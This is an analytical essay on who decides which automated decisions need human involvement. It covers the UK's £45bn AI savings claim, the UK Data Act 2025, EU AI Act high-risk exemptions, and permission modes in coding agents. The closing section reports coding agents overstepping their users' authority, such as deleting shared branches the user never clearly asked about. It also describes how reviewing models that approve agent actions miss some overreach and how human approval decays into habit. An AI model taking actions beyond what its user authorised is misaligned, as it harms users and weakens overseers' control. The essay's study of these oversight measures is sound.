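The £45 billion figure came from a different source than the Turing Institute's. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that a minister said it came from internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government technology unit. The CDDO had studied central government, the health service and the police, and officials scaled up the results to the entire public sector. About £36 billion was to come from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing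 fraud and error. The £36 billion was the cautious estimate, and the upper bound was £72 billion. The minister gave no date for the savings.

Like the Turing study, the CDDO analysis relied on the share of work that is routine. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, the news outlet POLITICO obtained some of the shares through freedom of information requests. They were 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, and 48% for executive officers. The business news site Verdict quotes the department's methodology note, which states that the analysis "solely considers the routine nature of tasks" and does not assess whether existing AI could automate them. The headline that AI could do 62% of an assistant's work therefore depends on the assumption that AI can do routine work.

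Ministers' descriptions of the estimate changed during 2025. In March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, spoke of "£45 billion savings in efficiency", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In an April answer to parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), the government attributed the £36 billion to "automating routine tasks" and expected a sizable part of the benefits to be cash savings for departments. By June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025), "over £45 billion" had become "up to £45 billion", which made the figure a maximum instead of a minimum.

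The Treasury did not include the £45 billion in the Spending Review of June 2025. When a member of parliament asked why, the minister Darren Jones replied that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Australian government, by contrast, put the expected savings from Robodebt into its budget before the scheme had started.

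The risk remains, however. Verdict reports that departments have also had to plan cuts to their running costs, and quotes Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, who warns that organisations typically make cuts first and then hope that technology will make up for them. A department in that position has a reason to call more of its cases routine, whether or not they are.

Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that the methodology was "perfectly good" but the result was still "a guess". The committee was more critical in June 2026. *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the committee's report, lists the "unsupported £45bn productivity claims" as an example of the hype that obstructs digital reform.

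### Making the work more routine

Much of the £36 billion depends on simplifying services before automating them. Straub and colleagues had similarly advised the government to automate general procedures that many services share, but their reason was that an individual service may soon disappear. Many services in their sample were only a few years old and existed because of events such as the pandemic and the UK's departure from the EU.

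The department's review found much that could be standardised. In 2021 the government had 44 different accounts and methods for people to prove who they were. The environment department ran four digital services for trade in agricultural food with nearly identical functions, because the policies behind them differed slightly. For some kinds of tax relief, people had to post a separate paper form, so many never claimed what they were entitled to. A single way to prove identity would help almost everyone, and an official's judgement seems to add nothing to it.

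The EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit, is the review's example of how far automation can go. The interior ministry worked with the tax and benefit departments to automate checks on whether more than 6 million people had lived in the country. These checks were one part of each decision, and official records were good evidence of residence, at least for people who had paid tax or claimed benefits.

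Standardising a decision is riskier than standardising a check. If the hardship grant's designers replaced the applicant's explanation with a menu of five reasons, the eighth task would become routine and the service would score 1, the maximum. Applicants' circumstances would be as varied as before, but the index would no longer reflect that variation. Simon's observation about simplifying a machine's surroundings applies here, so a government can raise its own score by redesigning its forms.

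### Measuring jobs instead of services

Later research has corrected some of the Turing study's weaknesses. In *Mapping the potential*, Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues (2025) used a survey of how public sector staff spend their time, so they did not need to assume that every task takes equally long. Werner (2025) gives the main result in the title of *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. "Support" is a weaker claim than "automate", and it covers teachers planning lessons as well as officials answering emails.

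In *Beyond Automation*, government researchers Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) collected adverts for 193,497 civil service vacancies between 2019 and 2024. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to split the adverts into about 1.5 million tasks and score each task's exposure to AI from 0 to 1. Tasks scoring 0.7 or more counted as highly exposed. Matthew Lyon, a co-author, had commented on the Turing study while he worked at the CDDO.

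The researchers also replaced the equal weights. They assumed that employers list the most important tasks first, and gave each task 75% of the weight of the one before it. Their example is a job in a visa office:

| Task in the advert | Exposure score | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Processing visit visa applications from several countries | 0.8 | 30% |
| Remote printing for casework | 0.9 | 23% |
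| Managing complex visa applications | 0.6 | 17% |
| Introducing new services | 0.4 | 13% |
| Managing change in the office | 0.3 | 10% |
| Leading work on staff matters | 0.2 | 7% |

The two highly exposed tasks take up 53% of the time. The researchers required 80% before treating a whole job as replaceable, so they counted 53% of the £38,680 salary, about £20,500, as a productivity gain. If the model had scored the complex applications 0.7 instead of 0.6, the gain would have risen to about £27,100. A difference of 0.1 is the smallest the model would normally make, because it nearly always scored in steps of that size.

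Whoever wrote the advert decided which visa applications counted as simple and which as complex. The model had access only to the advert's wording, not to the applications. Canada's visa department at least based its distinction on the outcomes of past cases.

Ledingham and colleagues also show how much exposure scores depend on the list of tasks. An economist's tasks had an average exposure of 0.74 as described in ISCO, the classification that the Turing researchers used, and 0.65 as described in an American list. With a threshold of 0.7, the economist would count as replaceable only on the ISCO list. Scores also varied widely among the 2,773 economist jobs in their adverts. The gap between the lists is a reason to check the Turing result with another list, though one occupation can't show that ISCO generally makes work look easier to automate.

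Only 7,779 of the 193,260 jobs in the final sample, or 4%, passed the 80% test. This is consistent with the Turing figure, because a job can include many simple transactions and still leave its holder with plenty of other work. The researchers estimated potential benefits of £6.3 billion a year for the civil service, but only £1.1 billion of that would come from salaries the government no longer had to pay. The other £5.2 billion is the value of time that officials could spend on something else. If the rest of the public sector is similar, the part of the £45 billion that departments would save in cash may be much smaller than the minister's "sizable" share suggests.

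The government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), official guidance for staff who write business cases, cites the £6.3 billion estimate and offers departments the same method for their own job descriptions. It adds £23.7 billion for health, education and the police, more than half of it from automating a quarter of the tasks in health. It also tells staff to test their assumptions with better and worse scenarios.

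The guidance also includes evidence from a trial in which about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Sneddon objects that saved time saves money only if the employer then cuts staff. The trial is closer to a real test than a score for a job advert, but the staff used Copilot for work such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. The result is encouraging for office work, but it does not show whether benefit claims or visa applications are safe to automate.

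The guidance warns that automated tools may sometimes make more wrong decisions than people do, and recommends comparing the number of incorrect decisions before and after automation. A department could do this for one of the 149 services by having software and experienced officials separately decide the same sample of past cases, then examining every disagreement. The result would cover only that service, but it would provide direct evidence about decisions, which the web pages and job adverts cannot.

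### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

While researchers were measuring routine work, Parliament changed the law on automated decisions without using routineness as a test. The UK kept the EU's data protection rules after Brexit, including Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, this article largely prohibited decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if no person was meaningfully involved. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, with minimal notice according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

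Data protection law now generally allows such decisions, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decisions and let them put their side, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. An organisation may use such data for a solely automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

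Suppose a council automates the hardship grant and asks only about income and rent. The general rule applies, even though deciding what counts as hardship takes judgement. If an applicant explains that a disability has raised the rent, the council is using health data, and the stricter rule applies. The act separates cases by the kind of data and the effect on the person, and has no equivalent of the German test of discretion or the Finnish test of individual consideration. Other public law may still restrict the council.

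The safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Suppose an official confirms 200 of the software's recommendations in a four-hour morning, an average of 72 seconds each. If this counts as meaningful involvement, the decisions are not solely automated and the applicants cannot rely on the act's right to human intervention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London councils, advises that human review must be more than "a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. It adds that some decisions outside the automated category still need human review under other rules.

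The act gives little help in judging the 72 seconds. It only requires the organisation to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's characteristics. But it lets a minister set out by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could make the test stricter by requiring the official to read the application, or looser by accepting a click on a summary. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulation.

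The minister can also decide which decisions have a "similarly significant" effect even though they do not change anyone's legal position. This could matter for visa triage like Canada's, where the effect may be only a delay. Under a third power, the minister can add safeguards or specify how organisations must provide them, but cannot amend the article that lists the basic ones.

The act sets different limits for the police and the intelligence services. For the police, only adverse decisions count as significant, and a force can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer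 could have stepped in but never looked at the file.

Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for regulations that define meaningful involvement, but ministers appear to have made none by late 2026. The data protection regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. For now, each agency has to make the initial judgment about whether its own staff are meaningfully involved, and it has fewer duties under the act if it concludes that they are.

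## The European Union: providers judge whether their own system does a minor task

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes strict duties on AI in sensitive fields such as benefits and visas. But a provider, the company or public body that develops a system, may exempt the system if it judges that the system does only a minor task. British agencies similarly judge their own staff's involvement in a decision.

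Under an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it also matters whether software makes a decision or only prepares one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in 2023, and its ruling goes against many claims that software only prepares decisions.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, which applies even if the person doesn't object. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's interests. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person reach a human, give their view and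 contest the outcome. Finland wrote its statute to fit the exception for national law. The United Kingdom has since dropped the general prohibition.

Because the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, it seems easy to avoid by having a person sign at the end. Two organisations can also split the work so that one calculates and the other decides. The credit agency SCHUFA, which scores how likely people in Germany are to repay, described its business this way.

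A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used that data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to an administrative court, which put the question to the Court of Justice.

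In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the borrower couldn't get a proper explanation from either company. The bank that made the final decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had made no decision.

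After this ruling, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by calling its software preparatory. If officials almost always follow a fraud score or a visa ranking, that output may count as the decision, and whoever produces it would then need one of the three exceptions.

The new test is harder to apply than the old one, though. A court could check whether a decision was "solely" automated by asking whether a person had taken part, but it has to study a lender's behaviour to find out whether the lender draws strongly on a score. The Court set no percentage as a threshold. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60%. The same score may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but not when it sends it to the second.

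Even the 98% figure does not prove that banks rely on the score. A bank that examined every applicant's accounts independently might refuse nearly all the same people because they are poor risks. Proving reliance would require knowing what the bank would have done without the score. The borrower cannot find that out, and SCHUFA may not know either.

### A test of purpose

Under the AI Act, the rules for a system depend first on its purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, scoring their credit and helping to examine visa applications. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. An authority that uses one to help make decisions about people must tell them, and they can ask for an explanation of a decision that harms them.

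According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a person's involvement does not exempt a listed use from the high-risk label. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the label, so a provider cannot also use it to avoid the label. The act is stricter here than Article 22, which does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision.

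The AI Act covers a narrower range of software than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to rule-based software and neural networks alike. The act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. It would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging or most of the automation that Finland's statute permits.

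### Four ways out of the high-risk list

Article 6(3) of the act exempts a system on the list if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. In the European Commission's reading, providers do not assess risk separately. A system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risks remain, but the conditions have to be read narrowly.

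The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. The recitals give the examples of turning unstructured information into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The Commission adds software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Such software arranges information without judging it. Software that marked documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" would not qualify, and an official in a hurry might never open the ones marked "less useful".

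A system can also qualify by improving work that a person has already finished. It may polish the language of a letter, flag contradictions in a completed report or link each conclusion to the evidence, but it must not produce a materially different result or change anyone's legal position. Software that makes a refusal letter easier to read is therefore exempt, but software that reworks the claim and proposes to approve it is subject to the full duties. This limit is reasonable, since the software's decision could be wrong too, but it means the tool most useful to a wrongly refused applicant is not exempt.

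The third condition covers software that looks for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them. The recitals give the example of checking whether a teacher's grades deviate from that teacher's usual pattern. A benefit office could compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones and show officials where they differ. The official must finish the assessment before the comparison, and a person must properly review the case before changing anything. The software must not derive criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. Canada's visa software does roughly that with its decision trees, so it could not use this exemption.

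Finally, a system may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files. The Commission looks at how close the task is to the final decision and whether the output is general or about the particular case. In its example, a chatbot that answers a caseworker's questions with facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. A chatbot that answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies for care benefits is high-risk, even though the caseworker makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

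The Commission is less convincing on summaries. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits because, it argues, the caseworker must still review the relevant information in the reports. But summarising 40 pages in one requires judging what matters. If the summary leaves out that the applicant can't climb stairs, the caseworker will find this out only by reading the report, which the summary is meant to save them from doing. Software can keep the exemption when it leaves the content of some pages out of a summary, even though it would lose the exemption for marking those pages as "less useful".

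This example also shows how the two laws can apply differently to the same system. Under the AI Act, a provider classifies a system by its intended purpose, before anyone uses it. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned the GDPR, the Court looked at what banks actually did with the score. A tool could therefore be exempt under the AI Act because its maker intended it as an aid, and still produce automated decisions under the GDPR because overworked officials follow it every time.

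### Profiling cancels the exemption

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling has to involve evaluating something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement. The European Commission explains that customs software scoring consignments by route and container number doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods.

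The rule protects staff as well as applicants. Software that compares hiring decisions with past patterns might meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and loses the exemption. This may discourage employers from presenting a performance monitor as quality control.

### One tool for benefit applications

Suppose a company sells benefit offices a tool that sorts applications by completeness. A later version also predicts who is likely to qualify.

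| What the tool does | Exempt under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Files documents by type and marks exact duplicates | Yes, as a narrow procedural task |
| Finds blank fields and returns the form to the applicant | Probably, as a narrow procedural task |
| Flags applications with possible inaccuracies or signs of fraud | No, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal |
| Puts applicants who are likely to be eligible first | No, because it evaluates people and affects when they get help |

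The tool stops qualifying for the exemption at the last step, if not before. Ranking cases by likely eligibility evaluates each one, so the company can't call the task procedural or preparatory. If the tool predicts eligibility from applicants' income, work history and household, it also profiles them, which would rule out the exemption by itself.

It may leave earlier if the completeness check is expanded. Software can detect that a payslip is missing without evaluating anyone. If it also judges whether the payslip is consistent with the rest of the application, it is checking for inaccuracies, which falls under the third row. The US tax authority had the same problem with homebuyers' settlement statements.

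A ranking can harm applicants even though it refuses nobody. An office with 1,000 applications waiting and enough staff to decide 50 a day would take 20 working days to reach the last applicant in order of arrival. Suppose a tool marks 600 of those applications as likely to succeed and puts them first, and another 30 such applications arrive each day and also go to the front. The favoured queue then shrinks by only 20 a day, so officials need 30 working days to reach the other 400. Anyone the tool wrongly placed among the 400 waits at least six weeks for an answer, although no official has decided against them.

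The company cannot avoid the high-risk label by selling the completeness check and the ranking as separate modules. If their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as a single system, so the completeness check loses its exemption. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together through linked actions. A scanner that is truly separable and doesn't feed the ranking can stay exempt.

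### Who would notice

The company's own developers would be the first to know that the new version ranks people. Before selling an exempt system, a provider must document the system's purpose, why it falls within a listed use, which condition exempts it and why it doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. A conscientious provider would repeat this assessment for the new version and conclude that the exemption no longer applies.

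If it does not, the benefit office is the next that could notice. Its officials see a sorted queue but may not know what the order is based on. The office could look up the tool in the database and compare the entry with what the tool does, but the Commission only encourages buyers to do this. The office would also have an incentive not to question the tool's classification, because a high-risk tool would bring duties for the office as well as the seller.

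The office can also become responsible for classifying the system. Under Article 25 of the act, a user who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. This could happen if the office buys a general sorting tool and sets it up to rank applicants by likely eligibility. A manager who sees this as a change of settings may not realise that the office now has those obligations.

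The applicants have the most to lose from a wrong classification but are the least likely to notice it. They experience only a delay. Because the provider has labelled the tool exempt, the act's duty to tell them about a high-risk system doesn't apply. They may therefore not know that a ranking exists, in which case they can hardly complain that the provider classified the tool wrongly.

The market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, may ask for the provider's written assessment, evaluate the system itself and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to get around those rules. Intent is hard to prove when conditions such as "preparatory" are so open to argument, so a provider with a plausible written assessment has some protection. The larger difficulty is that the authority first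 needs a reason to examine this tool rather than another.

### The position in late 2026

No authority can have enforced the exemption, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, came out that month and that the others are still in development.

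The rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A company that has sold a single unit before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model unchanged. This matters less for the benefit office, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as the European Commission notes. But an unchanged ranking tool could sort applications for years before then without meeting the high-risk requirements.

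The omnibus also kept the duty to register exempt systems but reduced the information that providers must enter. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for these systems in November 2025, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the political deal of May 2026 reinstated it. In the final regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They are right, and this is a reason to be wary of shorter entries, because journalists and welfare charities have only the database, while authorities can still request the full assessment.

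The guidelines are also unfinished. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It later extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final text. The Commission's own checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers providers to the draft. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

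The Commission can explain the exemption and can also change it through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that needs no new legislation. It may add conditions or modify the existing four, and it must delete one if there is reliable evidence that doing so is necessary to protect people. The change takes effect without a vote unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

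The Commission has begun to use other parts of the act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. Those requests concern the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence of how strictly national authorities will treat a sorting tool in a benefit office.

### For and against self-assessment

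The main argument for letting providers classify their own systems is that regulators could not vet them all. Translation, transcription and document sorting are now ordinary office software, and every such tool sold for use in benefits, schools, courts or border control might need a ruling. Several countries were late in setting up the authorities that would have made these rulings. While offices waited for a ruling, they would go on translating applications by hand, and applicants would wait longer with no gain in safety.

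Providers also know best what they built and for whom. Regulators don't normally approve high-risk systems before sale either. Among the uses in Annex III, the act currently involves outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, and providers of the others check their own compliance. It would be odd to require official permission to classify a tool as minor when a provider doesn't need permission to sell one it acknowledges is high-risk.

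A provider that declares its system high-risk accepts duties that apply to everything it then does with the system, while one that declares it exempt only has to write a memo and fill in a form. The provider therefore saves money by deciding that its own system is exempt. Canada's departments also score their own systems, using a questionnaire, but they answer to the government that wrote it. A software company's main pressure comes from competitors. If one of them calls its ranking tool "preparatory" and sells it for less, a company that reads the conditions strictly can lose customers.

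Most regulation relies on self-assessment to some extent, and it works fairly well when someone with the opposite interest can see the result. Taxpayers assess their own deductions, but the tax office has a reason to find the ones that are too high. Here the provider and the buyer both benefit from the exemption, and the applicant doesn't know about it. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about the most powerful AI models. I think the case for verification is at least as strong for exempt systems, because they are more numerous and attract less attention.

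The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no such exemption, so every listed use would have been high-risk. In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament wanted providers to notify the national authority of their reasons for claiming an exemption, and the authority would have had three months to object. A body that doesn't profit from the exemption could then have checked each claim, without making every provider wait for a licence. The final act replaced the notification with the database.

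The database could still serve a similar purpose if authorities checked entries at random, as German tax offices do with returns. An authority with 1,000 registered exemptions could examine 50 of them in depth. If ten turned out to be wrong, it could estimate that about 200 of the 1,000 were, and it would know which of the four conditions providers were interpreting too broadly. Random checks would miss systems that providers never registered, so the authority would also have to compare the database with the systems that benefit offices and schools had bought.

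## AI agents: users and developers decide what needs approval

Under the EU's AI Act, a software provider judges whether its own system does only a minor task. AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Here, by contrast, developers, employers and users share the decision about which actions the agent may take freely and which need approval first. A user may make that decision dozens of times a day.

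Coding agents offer the best evidence, because their makers publish the permission rules and some data on how people use them. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public API, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### One task, six permissions

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to correct the dates on customers' invoices, test the change and put it live. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings for such work. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

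| Step | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice code | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Change a file in the project | Asks the user | Runs freely |
| Run the tests | Asks the user | Second model reviews it |
| Install a software library the project already lists | Asks the user | Second model normally allows it |
| Upload the change to the team's shared copy of the code | Asks the user | Second model normally allows it |
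| Put the new invoices live for customers | Asks the user | Second model normally blocks it |

When the agent asks to run the tests in Manual mode, the developer can approve, refuse, switch to auto mode, or choose "don't ask again" for that command. Anthropic explains that "don't ask again" creates a rule that applies to every later session in the same project. A developer who chooses it just to finish the current task therefore also approves the command for future sessions. Permission to edit files, by contrast, ends with the session.

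Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode allows edits inside the project because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control, which records every change to the code. By this test, an action is routine if a mistake would be easy to reverse and would stay inside the project, whether or not a rule determines the right answer. A benefit office's decisions would pass this test less easily, because even if the office corrects a wrong refusal months later, the applicant may have lost a flat by then.

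Putting the invoices live fails the test. When auto mode blocks the step, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the developer. The developer can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it risky, so "put it live" may be too vague. The developer can also tighten the rules in plain words. If the developer says to wait for a review before deploying, the second model should block deployment until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened.

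Vague requests have caused trouble. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent searched the shared server for matching branches and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Like Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, the instruction clearly covers some cases and leaves others in doubt. Auto mode leaves the doubtful cases to the second model, which should block this deletion because it is irreversible and the user never clearly asked for it.

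### Who sets the starting point

The agent's developer has great influence, because many people never change a default. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though they might see one prompt offering to switch.

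*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting it grow with the agent's capability. The new default was such a choice. It reduced how much of the work users had to approve, but the model and the work it could do stayed the same.

Whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval depends first on where it acts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works by default in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and keeps it off the network. It edits files and runs commands inside the sandbox without asking, but asks before it changes files elsewhere or uses the network. Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control, so here too people have less to approve when changes are easier to undo.

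Employers can overrule their staff on what needs approval. Administrators can switch off auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI lets them restrict which approval policies employees may choose in Codex. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action outranks any rule that allows it, so employees can't exempt themselves from a company ban. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. For its own staff, OpenAI keeps Codex inside the sandbox and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar internet domain, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

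### When a model gives the approval

Codex can also send approval requests to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. The ratio depends on the work and the settings.

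The reviewing agent can let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed, and it refuses critical ones. It allows high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. If the review fails for technical reasons, the action does not run.

Unlike the software in approval-only automation, the reviewing agent may also refuse by itself. This is less worrying than it would be in a visa office, because refusals mainly delay the user, who can overrule many of them, while wrong approvals can do serious harm.

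When Anthropic tested the second model on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, the model blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Claude Code has since moved to a newer reviewing model.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as approval for more than it covered. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic concedes that people who carefully check every action might be worse off if they handed the job to the model, so its case for auto mode depends on how many people check that carefully.

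### How the line moves with experience

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 count. An earlier figure was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work.

Many users also turn off requests for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Agents gradually get to do more without approval as users change settings on their own computers, but nobody decides how much the agents may do in total.

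In the February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic explains this by saying that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead. This is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The comparison also doesn't show that any individual became more trusting, because people driven away by an early bad experience never reach 750 sessions.

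Users' reasons for interrupting lend some support to the monitoring explanation. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The longest stretches of independent work have also grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes contributed alongside better models.

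People are less involved when agents do harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, humans were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. Governments usually do the reverse. Canada's visa department, for example, partly automates simple files and leaves complex ones to officers. Agents partly compensate for the lower human involvement by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cannot tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

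At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 50% a year later. The share then reached 75%, with developers still reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. These figures don't show how closely developers read the code they approve.

### Trust or habit

A careful user and a careless one can both approve 97% of requests. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 are harmful. The careful user studies every request and refuses exactly those 30, while the careless user refuses 30 at random and catches, on average, about one harmful request.

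After some months, a careful user might reasonably stop checking a type of action that has never gone wrong. This trust is based on the action's record, and it ought to change if the record does. If the user approves requests regardless of what they contain, approval has become a habit.

Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

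Fifty harmless requests give an agent some track record, but they are a poor reason to approve a visibly dangerous command, so the decline looks like habit. But the testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted people to use. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users pay attention when a request concerns the direction of the work, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

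Data from real sessions point in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may reserve manual mode for riskier work.

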